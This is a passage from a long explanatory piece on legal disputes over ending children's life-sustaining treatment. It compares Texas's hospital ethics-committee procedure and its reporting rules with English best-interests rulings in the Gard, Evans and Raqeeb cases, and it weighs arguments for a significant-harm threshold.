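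Birdwell drew on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. At the hearing, they must be able to present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the decision-maker must be impartial. Birdwell inferred that a patient about to lose life support should get at least an evidentiary hearing with a lawyer, expert testimony and cross-examination. He added that Texas gave more protection to a parent accused of medical neglect and to a doctor facing professional review. The doctor gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing.

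Birdwell also objected that the Act set no standard of proof and did not define "medically inappropriate". The committee's chair had testified that members considered what the doctors and the family said, along with their own "combined wisdom", and weighed burdens against benefits. Birdwell thought a decision about a child should instead be based on the child's best interests. The committee's letter had used that phrase, but the Act did not require the committee to apply that standard.

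The hospital also argued that Tinslee would die of her disease rather than of the decision to stop treatment, so her right to life was not at stake. Birdwell replied that the ventilator was keeping her alive and that her mother wanted it to continue. The hospital further argued that the law should not force doctors to act against their conscience. Birdwell answered that they had started this treatment willingly and that the mother was asking them only to continue it. Under that reasoning, a family has more power over a ventilator already running than over one that doctors have yet to start, which could make doctors more hesitant to try treatment when the outlook is uncertain.

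The 2023 amendments met some of these complaints:

| | Trinity Lewis in 2019 | Texas law since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | Five days; the law required two | Seven days |
| Lawyer | No guaranteed right | May attend with the family |
| Outside medical expert | Not admitted in practice | May attend with the family |
| Questioning the hospital's doctors | No right | No express right, but the family may respond |
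| Members from outside the hospital | Three of the 22 present | None required |
| Standard of proof | None | None |

The longer notice period changed less than it may seem, because families in 2011 already received 7.9 days' notice on average, according to Lunsford. It still helps any family that would otherwise get only two days.

The court held that Trinity Lewis had shown a "probable right to relief", which was enough for a temporary injunction until a trial, but it did not strike down the Act. The Supreme Court of Texas declined to review the decision in October 2020. Cook Children's Medical Center (2020) then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which refused the case on 11 January 2021 (*Cook Children's Medical Center v. T. L*, 2020). Neither refusal was a ruling on the constitutional question. The 2020 decision therefore remains a regional court's preliminary view of how a hospital applied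 the old rules to one child, and a court would have to consider the current procedure separately.

### What Texas now collects and publishes

Since 1 September 2023, hospitals have had to report each case to the state's Health and Human Services Commission within 180 days of notifying the family of a committee meeting (Texas Health and Safety Code, section 166.054, *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes*). The report must include how long the patient had been in hospital, whether and when the committee met, and whether the patient transferred, went home, died on life support or had it stopped after the 25 days. It must also include the patient's sex, race, age group and type of insurance. The individual reports are confidential, and nobody can use them in lawsuits against doctors or hospitals or in disciplinary proceedings.

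The form has no place to record the diagnosis, the reason for calling treatment inappropriate, or whether the committee agreed with the doctor. Even if hospitals reported every case, the forms would show how often hospitals stop treatment, but not how often committees disagree with doctors or on what grounds.

The commission must publish totals by 1 April each year, however few cases there are, including the numbers of notices, meetings, transfers, deaths on life support and withdrawals. It must withhold only the breakdowns by sex, race, age and insurance, and by what happened to patients after withdrawal, until there are at least ten reports. A later annual report must then include the breakdowns for the earlier years. The delay makes it harder to identify individual patients, but it could last for years if hospitals use the procedure as rarely as some surveys suggest.

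Only one annual report appears to be public. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that the commission received no reports between 1 September and 31 December 2023. Hospitals may still have used the procedure in that period, because even one that gave notice on the first day of the new law had until 28 February 2024 to report it. The cover is dated April 2025, but the commission probably wrote the report in spring 2024, since it mentions new rules expected by the end of that year. The commission does not appear to have published figures for 2024 or 2025, which the law required by April 2025 and April 2026.

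There are no statewide figures on the race or insurance of patients who go through the procedure, and only scattered information about their age. *Institutional policies on determination of medically inappropriate interventions* (2007) describes five terminally ill children at two Houston hospitals. A doctor at Texas Children's Hospital said in 2014 that its committee decided every year or two to end a child's treatment, and the committee chair at Cook Children's testified that doctors there started the procedure "[m]aybe once a year". Even the breakdowns that Texas has promised will not be enough to detect bias. If half the patients in a year were uninsured, for example, researchers would also need to know how many uninsured patients were in intensive care with similar illnesses, and how many of their families had asked for treatment to continue.

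## How did the courts decide the cases of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans?

Judges ruled for the hospital in the cases of Charlie Gard in 2017 and Alfie Evans in 2018. Both boys were babies on ventilators whose parents wanted to take them abroad. When parents object to ending a child's life-sustaining treatment, an English hospital normally has to ask a High Court judge whether treatment should continue, whereas a Texas hospital can end it through its own ethics committee.

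### How a case reaches a judge

The NHS trust that runs the hospital applies to the Family Division of the High Court. It relies on the court's inherent jurisdiction, a long-standing non-statutory power to protect children, and sometimes also on the Children Act 1989. The trust does not have to accuse the parents of neglect. It asks for declarations, which are formal rulings on what is lawful, typically that withdrawing the ventilator and giving only palliative care is in the child's best interests. A declaration does not order the doctors to stop treatment, but they have little freedom to continue because English law forbids them to give a child treatment that is not in the child's best interests.

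Parents normally consent to treatment for their child. In *GOSH v Gard* (2017), Mr Justice Francis of the High Court rejected the "absurd notion" that Charlie was a prisoner of the National Health Service. He explained that the hospital had gone to court because it had no power to decide for Charlie.

The judge makes the child a party to the case and appoints a guardian, who appoints lawyers for the child. Guardians come from Cafcass, a public body that advises the family courts about children. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017), a guardian must act only for the child's benefit and have no conflicting interest. The guardian can therefore oppose the parents, the hospital or both. Charlie's and Alfie's guardians both supported the hospital.

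The parents have no similar guarantee of a lawyer. Charlie's parents found a legal team that worked for free, and Francis said he could not imagine that anyone had intended parents in their position to go without legal help. Alfie's parents used six law firms during the dispute, but his father, a 21-year-old who had left school at 16 and trained as a plasterer, argued their case himself at the main hearing.

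### How a judge applies best interests to a child

In the High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* (2017), Mr Justice Francis started from what the Court of Appeal had called the "intellectual milestones" in *Wyatt*, a 2005 case about a severely ill child. Under these, a judge must decide what is in the child's best interests, treating the child's welfare as paramount and looking at the question from the child's assumed point of view. There is a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, but other considerations can outweigh it. Best interests include medical, emotional and other kinds of welfare, and the Court of Appeal suggested that judges draw up a balance sheet.

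Mr Justice Holman gave more detail in *An NHS Trust v MB* in 2006, a case in which he refused to let a hospital withdraw a small boy's ventilator. His main propositions were:

- The judge makes an independent decision. The judge does not ask whether the doctors or the parents are being reasonable, or what he or she would want for a child of their own.
- Best interests include pleasure, pain and the human instinct to survive.
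- Nobody can weigh these things mathematically. Prolonging life counts heavily, but suffering and other burdens can outweigh it if they are great enough and the child's pleasures and quality of life are small enough.
- The parents' views deserve careful consideration, especially when they spend a great deal of time with the child. Their own wishes are irrelevant, except where they show how much the child gains from the relationship.

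An English judge therefore has to assess the child's quality of life openly, which Texas law forbids a hospital committee to do. Parents can also lose even if their view is reasonable, because the judge decides what is best for the child, not whether the parents' choice is acceptable.

Francis also relied on *Aintree v James*, a 2013 Supreme Court ruling about an adult. Under that ruling, the question is whether the treatment is in the patient's best interests, not whether dying is. Giving treatment that fails this test is unlawful. This matters most when treatment keeps a child alive but the child seems to get nothing from it and probably does not suffer. The presumption in favour of life then points towards continuing, but *Aintree* requires a positive reason to keep treating. Alfie's case raised this problem more sharply than Charlie's.

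### Charlie Gard's illness and the New York therapy

Charlie Gard was born on 4 August 2016, apparently healthy. Within weeks his parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, noticed that he could not lift his head as well as other babies his age. On 11 October he went to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, lethargic and breathing shallowly, and he needed a ventilator from then on.

Genetic tests in November found mutations in both copies of a gene called RRM2B. Cells need this gene to maintain the DNA in their mitochondria, which turn food and oxygen into energy. Charlie's muscle had only 6% as much mitochondrial DNA as that of healthy children his age, and doctors diagnose depletion syndrome below 35%. By the following spring he could not move his arms or legs or breathe for himself. He was deaf and had severe epilepsy.

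Charlie's mother read about nucleoside therapy, a powder mixed into a patient's feed to help the body make mitochondrial DNA. Doctors had given it to 18 patients with a different mitochondrial condition, TK2 deficiency, which mainly weakens the muscles. In late December another parent asked Michio Hirano, a neurologist in New York who had treated some of these patients, whether it might help Charlie. Hirano replied that it could in theory, and suggested a three-month trial.

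Great Ormond Street came close to trying the therapy. A brain scan in early January appeared to show no structural damage, the hospital's mitochondrial specialist drafted an application to its ethics committee, and staff provisionally booked a tracheostomy for 16 January. But on 9 or 10 January, Charlie began having seizures, which continued on and off until the 27th. On 13 January, doctors told his parents that he now had severe epileptic brain disease and that the therapy would be futile. The hospital applied to the court in February.

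### The evidence on the therapy

The results in TK2 deficiency were encouraging. All 18 patients were alive, and four of eight could spend less time on a ventilator. On the most natural reading of Hirano's evidence, mice with the condition had lived for up to 36 days instead of about 13, nearly three times as long. Francis recorded this as about 4% of a normal mouse's lifespan, which makes the benefit sound very small.

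But the court could learn little about Charlie from these results. Nobody had tried the therapy on a person or even a mouse with his mutation. To help his brain, it would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. Hirano thought some of the therapy would probably cross, but could not say whether it would be enough. He had never treated anyone with brain disease like Charlie's, and he agreed that the therapy could not repair structural damage.

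Hirano became more pessimistic after seeing a recent recording of Charlie's brain activity. He told the court by telephone that the damage was worse than he had thought and that the therapy was unlikely to help Charlie's brain. He described the chance as low but not zero, and accepted that he could not say whether the chance of meaningful recovery was small or vanishingly small. He would still have treated Charlie in the United States if the parents wanted it and could pay, although he had not yet examined him. The neurologist the parents had instructed agreed with the hospital on almost every important point.

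### The therapy and the ventilator

On 11 April 2017, Francis found that the therapy's chance of any benefit was "as close to zero as makes no difference" and called the therapy futile. In ethicists' terms, this was a finding of quantitative futility, and the evidence for it was strong.

The judge spent much less time on whether Charlie should stay on the ventilator without the therapy. Having decided that the therapy was not in Charlie's best interests, he wrote that it "must follow" that the hospital could withdraw ventilation. A child may benefit from staying alive even when no new treatment can help, so this would not follow in every case. It did here because the parents had accepted that Charlie's life as it was then was not worth sustaining without hope of improvement. "We would not fight for the quality of life he has now," his mother told the court. They wanted a three-month trial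 of the therapy, and his father said they would let go if Charlie did not improve.

Francis also heard evidence that intensive care was hurting Charlie. The hospital's mitochondrial specialist thought Charlie probably felt more than a low level of pain. A nurse who had spent over 200 hours at his bedside said that nobody could know. His parents said he disliked heel pricks and having his nose suctioned, but believed he enjoyed being tickled.

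The Court of Appeal separated the two findings more clearly in a passage that the European Court of Human Rights quoted. The powder might cause nothing worse than a bowel upset. Any serious harm would come from keeping Charlie on life support so that he could take it. The argument against a trial therefore depended on both how much he was suffering and how unlikely the therapy was to work. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance might have justified a trial if he felt almost nothing, but three months of painful ventilation would have been much harder to justify. Nobody gave the court a figure for the chance of success, and the evidence about his pain was much less certain than the evidence about the therapy.

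### The appeals and the July rehearing

The parents argued on appeal that a court should override their choice of treatment only if that treatment was likely to cause Charlie significant harm. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 23 May because a therapy with no prospect of benefit was not a real alternative, and added that the parents' plan would probably cause him significant harm. On 8 June the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Lady Hale explained that parents cannot be the only judges of a disputed question about their child, who must have an independent voice.

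The parents then applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judges declared the application inadmissible on 27 June. According to the Court of Appeal's later summary in *Evans & Anor v Alder Hey Children’s NHS Foundation Trust & Anor* (2018), they found that England had suitable legal rules, took account of the views of the family and doctors, and let people go to court when the right decision was in doubt. The Strasbourg judges reviewed whether the English system was fair and did not decide for themselves whether Charlie should live.

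Within days, the parents' solicitors told the hospital there was new evidence. Hirano now thought the therapy was markedly more likely to help because of new laboratory findings, and the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome was willing to take Charlie. Great Ormond Street asked Francis to look at the case again. He said he would change his decision only for compelling new evidence, and invited Hirano to London to examine Charlie.

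Hirano came, and specialists from several countries met on 17 July. They agreed that Charlie needed more scans, which showed that fat had replaced much of the muscle in some parts of his body and that other parts had no muscle left. His parents then accepted that even experimental treatment could not help him. Francis confirmed his original declarations on 24 July, now without opposition. Charlie died on 28 July 2017, a week before his first birthday.

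By the time of the second ruling, Charlie had spent another 104 days on the ventilator without the therapy, longer than the trial Hirano had proposed. Francis could not have known in April that the case would last so long. But if the hospital was right about Charlie's pain, the appeals exposed him to most of the suffering the April ruling was meant to prevent.

### Alfie Evans's undiagnosed disease

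Alfie Evans was born in Liverpool on 9 May 2016 and at first seemed well. At six months he was behaving like a baby of two months or less, and a brain scan on 30 November showed abnormalities that did not fit any particular disease. Two weeks later he arrived at Alder Hey Children's Hospital with a fever and seizures, and he soon needed a ventilator. He also developed severe pneumonia.

Doctors warned Alfie's parents, Tom Evans and Kate James, that he might not survive the pneumonia, but he did. In *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust v Evans* (2018), Mr Justice Hayden of the High Court described this recovery as crucial to how the father saw the case. Evans thought the doctors had given up too soon, and took the recovery as a sign that his son could get better in other ways.

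Later scans showed that the disease had destroyed 70% of Alfie's brain by August 2017, according to the Court of Appeal's *E (A Child), Re* (2018). Hayden asked for another scan to get current evidence. That scan, on 2 February 2018, showed that fluid had replaced most of the white matter, which connects different parts of the brain. The thalami, which relay sensation, were no longer visible. Recordings of electrical activity in Alfie's brain were essentially flat apart from seizures.

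Nobody could identify Alfie's disease, though specialists suspected a mitochondrial disorder. Doctors could still see the extent of the damage directly. Evans hoped that a diagnosis would lead to a treatment, but the doctors answered that it would not restore the lost tissue. Every specialist who reported on Alfie, including those his parents had approached in Rome and Munich, agreed that the damage was untreatable.

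### Hayden's reasons

After seven days of evidence, Hayden ruled on 20 February 2018 that ventilation was no longer in Alfie's best interests. He had studied the father's videos, including one in which Alfie seemed to yawn, and had called the hospital's neurologist back to explain them. The neurologist said that so little of Alfie's brain remained that the yawn could only be a reflex. He thought it highly unlikely that Alfie was aware of pain, but neither he nor the other doctors could rule it out.

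Charlie's parents had accepted that their son's present life was not worth sustaining, but Alfie's had not, so Hayden had to address that question himself. He accepted that life has value in itself, "however tenuous", and took the parents' Catholic faith into account. He disagreed with the guardian, who thought that Alfie's life had lost its dignity. Hayden had visited the hospital, where toys and football shirts surrounded the bed, and found the atmosphere peaceful and happy.

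Hayden weighed this against the certainty that Alfie would not recover, the possibility that he was in pain, and his need for peace and privacy at the end of his life. He concluded that continued ventilation "now compromises Alfie's future dignity and fails to respect his autonomy". This is the weakest part of his reasoning. Alfie had never been able to form wishes about his treatment, so it is hard to see how ventilation could fail to respect his autonomy. Hayden also did not explain why the ventilator would take away a dignity that Alfie had kept during more than a year on it.

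The guidance that Hayden quoted from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health contained a better argument, that life-sustaining treatment may not be in a child's best interests if the child is too severely ill to benefit from being alive, even without signs of pain. This fits the rule in *Aintree* that treatment needs a positive justification. But the college also recognised that some families think very limited awareness is reason enough to continue. Doctors could establish that Alfie would never be aware of his surroundings, but whether staying alive could still benefit him was a question of value, much as it had been for Helga Wanglie.

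### The proposed move to Rome

The Bambino Gesù hospital was willing to give Alfie a tracheostomy and a feeding tube through his abdomen, and to keep him on a ventilator. Its doctors had no treatment for the disease and warned that the journey might cause seizures and further brain damage. If the doctors in Rome found no solution, Evans wanted to take Alfie to Munich, where the intensive care specialist Nikolaus Haas proposed the same operations and also offered to train the parents to ventilate Alfie at home. According to the Supreme Court's *In the matter of Alfie Evans* (2018), the parents would have accepted withdrawal after about six months if Alfie still had no prospect of improvement.

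Haas asked how doctors could object that a flight was too risky when their own plan would end in Alfie's death. This was a good question if the only aim was to keep him alive, but Hayden replied in effect that the aim was to keep Alfie comfortable, and that the journey would be a burden and he might die on the way. Hayden might have accepted those risks if there had been any prospect of treatment, so his decision about Rome depended on his decision about the ventilator. The Court of Appeal later pointed out in *Evans & Anor v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust & Anor* (2018) that if ventilation had been in Alfie's best interests, he could have had it in Liverpool.

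The parents again argued for a significant harm test, but lost in the Court of Appeal on 6 March and in the Supreme Court on 20 March. The Supreme Court called best interests the "gold standard" for such decisions, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a first application later that month. The parents' new barrister then argued for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone who is unlawfully detained. In the High Court's *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust v Evans & Ors* (2018), Hayden called this argument "entirely misconceived" and approved the hospital's plan for the end of Alfie's life. The Court of Appeal agreed on 16 April that a hospital does not detain a child by treating him, and that parents could not reopen the best interests decision under "a different legal label".

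On 23 April the European Court of Human Rights rejected a second application, as Law & Religion UK reported in *ECtHR rules application in Alfie Evans case inadmissible* (2018). Italy made Alfie a citizen the same day, hoping this would let him travel at once. Hayden held that the English courts still had jurisdiction because Alfie lived in England and had never been to Italy. Paul Diamond, the parents' barrister, wrote in his note *Alfie Evans* (2018) that the case went to the Court of Appeal four times and to the Supreme Court and the European Court twice each.

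### The days after the ventilator

Staff removed the ventilator at 9.45 that evening, and Alfie kept breathing. After six or seven hours they began giving him fluids, and some oxygen through his nose. The next day his parents asked Hayden to reconsider, arguing that Alfie was significantly better than the court had thought. Hayden refused in the High Court's *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust v Evans & Anor* (2018), explaining that the brain stem was "just about" sustaining Alfie's breathing and that almost nothing else of the brain was left. The Court of Appeal rejected a last appeal on 25 April, noting that the parents had no medical evidence that his breathing changed the outlook. Alfie died on 28 April 2018, more than four days after staff removed the ventilator.

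Alfie's survival was consistent with the main prognosis, since a patient with a working brain stem may breathe without being aware. Professor Cross, who had reviewed Alfie independently for the hospital, had said that Alfie might breathe briefly but predicted that this would not keep him alive. The hospital's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that a doctor had warned the parents just beforehand that nobody could say whether Alfie would live for minutes, days or longer.

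The judges had been too definite in saying that Alfie needed the ventilator. Hayden had written in February that Alfie was "unable to sustain his own respiratory effort", and on 20 April the Supreme Court stated that he could not breathe without sophisticated medical treatment. The mistake is understandable, because doctors had tried several times to wean him off the ventilator without success, but it gave his parents a reason to doubt what else they had heard.

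Alfie's death does not show how long he could have lived with continued treatment. Martin Samuels, a respiratory specialist chosen by the parents, had thought that good intensive care could "sustain him for a long time". Samuels still recommended withdrawal because Alfie could not recover and might be suffering, and neither reason depended on how long Alfie breathed unaided.

### Public campaigns and the naming of staff

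Charlie's parents raised about £1.2 million for treatment in America, and President Trump and the Vatican became involved. Staff at Great Ormond Street received serious threats and abuse, but Mr Justice Francis was satisfied that the parents had no part in this. In Liverpool, the Court of Appeal heard that supporters had blocked roads around Alder Hey, frightened patients and staff, and entered the intensive care unit, though no court had tested these reports. A law student working for the Christian Legal Centre, a campaigning organisation, wrote to Evans that he could lawfully remove Alfie from the hospital, advice the judges called false. Evans went to the hospital on 12 April with a foreign doctor and an air ambulance crew, and the confrontation ended with a call to the police.

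Courts in these cases often make orders forbidding anyone to name the staff, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Abbasi and another v Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2025) has made such orders harder to keep in force. The parents of Zainab Abbasi and Isaiah Haastrup, two children who had died, wanted to speak publicly about the children's care and to be free to identify the staff (Cross and Hogarth, 2025). The court unanimously dismissed the hospitals' appeals on 16 April 2025. According to Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court ruling gives much needed clarity regarding reporting restrictions orders* (2025), a note by solicitors for one of the hospitals, only the clinicians can seek continued anonymity once the best interests case is over. *Abbasi and Haastrup*, by another law firm, Bevan Brittan, adds that clinicians will need evidence of the specific effect on their rights.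 A nurse who fears abuse after a case ends may therefore have to go to court rather than rely on the hospital.

### How the two cases differ

| | Charlie Gard | Alfie Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | RRM2B mitochondrial depletion, confirmed by genetic tests | None, but probably a mitochondrial disorder |
| Parents' proposal | Three-month trial of an untested therapy in America | Longer ventilation in Rome, then perhaps Munich or at home |
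| Prospect of improvement | Close to zero | None |
| Pain | Likely, according to the hospital's specialist | Unlikely, but doctors could not rule it out |
| Parents' view of the child's present life | Not worth sustaining without hope of improvement | Worth sustaining for at least some months |

The courts went further in overriding the parents in Alfie's case than in Charlie's. Charlie's parents agreed with the hospital about his current quality of life and disagreed mainly about whether a therapy could improve it, which was a question for medical evidence. Alfie's parents wanted treatment to continue even though nobody was offering a cure, and the treatment was probably not hurting him. The Supreme Court acknowledged that no judge had found their plan likely to cause him significant harm.

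When parents and doctors disagreed about what a child could feel or do, both judges accepted the doctors' view. Charlie's mother had spent some 3,200 hours with him and was sure she could tell when he was awake, but the hospital's doctors found no evidence that he had a cycle of sleeping and waking. The judges had good reason to side with the doctors on this question, because scans and electrical recordings supported them, and parents can easily mistake a reflex or a seizure for a response.

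It is harder to say how much the parents' values counted. The Court of Appeal said that Hayden could not have given the views of Alfie's parents greater respect, and that the medical evidence was so unanimous that he could have decided the case in one day instead of seven. This shows that he listened carefully, but not that their views could have changed the result. In Charlie's case, the Court of Appeal had said that parents' views are likely to be decisive when other things are equal. It gave the example of a child whose parents wanted a different form of radiotherapy from the one doctors proposed. Neither treatment was better than the other, so the judge let the parents decide.

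## Should courts override parents only to prevent significant harm?

The radiotherapy case concerned Ashya King, a five-year-old with a brain tumour. Charlie's parents relied on it when they argued for a significant harm test.

At present, the judge chooses whichever available course is best for the child. Under a significant harm test, the hospital would have to prove that the parents' choice was likely to cause significant harm before the judge could make that decision. Without that proof, the parents' choice would stand, even if the judge thought another course better.

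Suppose the doctors' plan scores seven out of ten for the child's welfare and the parents' plan scores five. A judge applying the best interests test has to choose the doctors' plan, but if significant harm begins below three, a judge applying the harm test cannot override the parents.

When parents refuse a treatment that could save their child's life, the two tests usually lead to the same decision. The Irish Times' *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (2026) describes one such case. The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother's wishes* (2026) describes another, in which an Irish judge ordered medication for a teenager whose mother did not accept that she had epilepsy and blamed "electromagnetic" forces for her seizures. Both mothers would probably have lost under a harm test too.

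The harm test and the best interests test can lead to different outcomes when parents want treatment to continue. Suppose a girl is permanently unconscious, feels nothing and is stable on a ventilator. A good hospital abroad will take her, her parents have the money, and the flight is safe. Nobody can show that the plan will hurt her, so under the harm test the court would let her parents take her. Under the best interests test, the judge needs a positive reason to continue treatment, as the Supreme Court held in *Aintree*. If the judge finds that she gains nothing from being alive, the court will rule against her parents.

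### The argument for a threshold

The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema made the best-known case for a harm threshold in 2004. He was writing about parents who refuse treatment, and thought the state should overrule them only when their refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. He added other conditions, including that the treatment be effective and that most parents would find the intervention reasonable. Adapted to a case like Charlie's, the argument runs:

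1. Parents normally decide for their children, and the state does not intervene just because another choice would be better.
2. The state may intervene when the parents' choice is likely to cause significant harm.
3. Medical decisions are no different in this respect.
4. Some parents want treatment that a competent hospital is willing to give and that is unlikely to cause significant harm.
5. A court should therefore not stop those parents.

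The first two premises describe English law outside hospitals fairly well. A local authority cannot take a child into care merely because foster parents would do a better job. Supporters quoted in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Disagreements in the care of critically ill children* (2023) point out that parents also have more freedom over their child's education than over medical treatment.

The third premise is harder to defend. A doctor has a duty to the child that a neighbour who disapproves of how the family lives does not, and a doctor who thinks a treatment is wrong for a patient cannot simply defer to the parents. Demanding treatment also requires other people's work, while refusing it does not. That difference is much smaller when another hospital is willing to treat the child and the money is private, because the parents then need the first hospital only to allow the transfer.

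Richard Gordon, the barrister for Charlie's parents, limited his argument to cases of this kind. According to Serjeants' Inn's *Appeal judges uphold decision to withdraw life-support for Charlie Gard* (2017), he told the Court of Appeal that the doctors had usurped the parents' right to decide, and that the court had no jurisdiction without significant harm. He relied on the judgment that let Ashya King's parents take him to Prague for proton therapy, in which Mr Justice Baker wrote that the state "has no business interfering" with parents unless the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. Gordon also argued that overriding parents in any other case would breach their right to respect for family life.

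### Why the courts said no

According to Cave and Nottingham in *Who Knows Best (Interests)?*, Lord Justice McFarlane's main reading was that Baker had applied the best interests test to two equally good options. McFarlane said that if Baker had meant to create a separate rule, Baker was wrong, because earlier decisions did not support it. He added that parents in such an appalling position may lose their objectivity and be willing to "try anything".

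The point about precedent settled the appeal, but it is not a reason for Parliament to leave the law unchanged. The point about objectivity is better, because parents who have spent months at a bedside may be unable to see that their child is suffering. But this supports an independent check on the parents, which a harm test would also provide, and it is a weaker argument when the child feels nothing.

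Cave and Nottingham welcome the ruling because it puts the child's interests above the parents' rights, but acknowledge that hospitals and courts apply the best interests standard differently. Doctors generally accept it when both parents decline to vaccinate a child, yet when parents have disagreed and gone to court, judges have ordered vaccination as being in the child's best interests. Hospitals therefore already apply an informal threshold, overlooking many choices they consider second best and deciding for themselves which ones are bad enough to take to a judge.

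### Is harm any clearer than best interests?

In the Serjeants' Inn article, the barrister Bridget Dolan objected that nobody would know how to define significant harm or when to ask a judge. Supporters can reply that family courts already use the phrase when deciding whether to take children into care, but those cases are mostly about abuse and neglect. They give little guidance on whether ten years of unconscious life on a ventilator is a harm. In the cases where the choice of test matters most, harm is about as vague as best interests. The threshold would still matter when a judge was unsure, because the hospital would have to prove significant harm before the judge could weigh the options.

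Continued treatment may itself be the significant harm that the test requires. The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal that this was probably true for Charlie, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Charlie Gard case*, so his parents would have lost under their own test. For a child who feels nothing, the answer depends on whether indignity counts as harm. If it does, as Mr Justice Hayden's reasoning about Alfie suggests, a hospital could meet the test in almost any case, and the test would change little. If only pain and distress count, the parents of an unconscious child could hardly ever lose, however long they wanted treatment to continue. Supporters of the test have to choose between these definitions, and in doing so they make the same value judgement that they hoped to take away from judges.

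Dolan also asked whether parents could compel doctors to treat. A rule limited to transfers would still require staff to continue treatment, though only until the child left. In the Nuffield Council's survey, 66% of healthcare professionals said they had experienced moral distress because of disagreements, typically from giving care they believed was wrong for the child. A harm test might not be kinder to parents. Critics told the Nuffield Council that it hurts parents to hear that they do not have their child's best interests at heart, but hearing that they would cause significant harm could hurt just as much.

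### Tafida Raqeeb

Tafida Raqeeb's case closely resembled the example of the girl who feels nothing. She was four when a malformed blood vessel burst in her brain in February 2019. In March her doctors told her parents that she was extremely unlikely to survive, and that if she did, she would need intensive care for a few months. By September every doctor in the case agreed that she could live for ten to twenty years on a ventilator.

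Her parents, who are Muslim, believed it would be a sin to withdraw treatment. They found the Gaslini, a children's hospital in Genoa that was willing to take her, and secured private funding. The Italian doctors did not expect to improve her condition, but they thought she should have more time before anyone settled her prognosis. They proposed a tracheostomy and a feeding tube so that she might eventually live at home. The Royal London Hospital refused to let her go to Italy and asked the High Court to declare that withdrawing treatment was in her best interests.

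In *Raqeeb v Barts NHS Foundation Trust*, MacDonald (2019) refused on 3 October 2019 to approve the withdrawal of Tafida Raqeeb's life support. He applied the best interests test rather than a harm test, and called the case "very finely balanced". He found that Tafida probably had minimal awareness and probably felt no pain in her usual state. The hospital argued that nobody could rule out pain, and that she was likely to develop problems such as epilepsy, a curved spine and fractures. MacDonald replied that a court must decide what is more likely than not, and should keep to that standard when the outcome is a child's death.

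MacDonald accepted that treatment was futile in the technical sense, since it would restore almost nothing, but he held that a child without pain or awareness could still benefit from being alive. English judges had already held, in the case of an unconscious man, Anthony Bland, that people have interests beyond what they consciously experience. That reasoning had helped to justify ending Bland's treatment, because he could be wronged by indignity he would never feel. MacDonald used it to support continuing Tafida's treatment. If she could have interests she was unaware of, she could also benefit from being at home with her family and living according to the faith in which they were raising her.

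The most striking evidence came from a Manchester intensive care specialist, who said that on any given day British units were ventilating several children in a broadly similar condition. Many lived at home, came in with pneumonia and went home again without anyone raising the question of withdrawing life support. Tafida's own intensive care doctor agreed that this happened, and said it could depend on how the injury arose. This made it hard for the hospital to argue that no reasonable doctor would keep her alive.

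MacDonald distinguished Tafida's case from earlier ones. Unlike Charlie, Tafida was not going abroad for an untested therapy and was probably not in pain. Unlike Alfie, she could travel with little risk, and doctors on both sides thought she could go home. These differences are real, but her case was still similar to Alfie's. He was probably not in pain either, and he too might have gone home on a ventilator. But Hayden counted the possibility of pain against continuing treatment, whereas MacDonald would not treat a possibility as a fact. A different judge might have decided either case differently.

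Under a harm test, Tafida's parents would probably have won without a judge having to decide whether her life was worth prolonging. They had also tried to avoid that question by relying on her right, as an EU citizen, to receive treatment in another member state. MacDonald held that the hospital had acted unlawfully by ignoring this right, but could still justify keeping her in London until a court had considered her best interests. She arrived in Italy later that month. At the end of his judgment, MacDonald acknowledged that cases where the patient feels no pain put the best interests test "under some stress", because judges must then rely on ideas such as dignity and the sanctity of life, on which people differ.

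### Reasonable disagreement

In their 2018 book *Ethics, Conflict and Medical Treatment for Children*, the ethicists Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, who had taken opposite sides over Charlie's treatment, argue that when informed and reasonable people disagree about what is best for a child, the parents should normally decide, within the limits of what a health system can fairly provide. Unlike a pure harm test, this approach requires the judge to ask whether a reasonable person could hold the parents' view. It would have favoured Tafida's parents, since experienced doctors in Genoa were prepared to do what they asked. But someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and finding one willing doctor somewhere in the world cannot be enough to show that a disagreement is.

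Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson, in *Raqeeb, Haastrup and Evans*, argue that courts can reach inconsistent decisions because a child's best interests are hard to identify. MacDonald himself had allowed a hospital to withdraw Isaiah Haastrup's ventilator in 2018. Cameron and colleagues do not think the law necessarily has to change, and would instead limit treatment on grounds of distributive justice, the fair sharing of scarce resources. This could justify an NHS hospital in refusing to ventilate a child for twenty years, but distributive justice gives much less reason to stop parents from taking a child abroad at their own expense.

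Two later cases ended in withdrawal. Archie Battersbee, aged 12, suffered a severe brain injury at home in April 2022. A judge first found that he was dead, although doctors had been unable to complete the usual brain-stem tests. The Court of Appeal set that finding aside, and Hayden then ruled that continued treatment was not in his best interests. He died on 6 August after staff withdrew it. Indi Gregory, a baby with a mitochondrial disease, died in November 2023 after Mr Justice Peel refused to let her move to the Bambino Gesù hospital in Rome, even though Italy had made her a citizen. Peel found that treatment was causing her significant pain, so a harm test would probably not have changed the result, though it might well have done so for Alfie.

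### Charlie's Law

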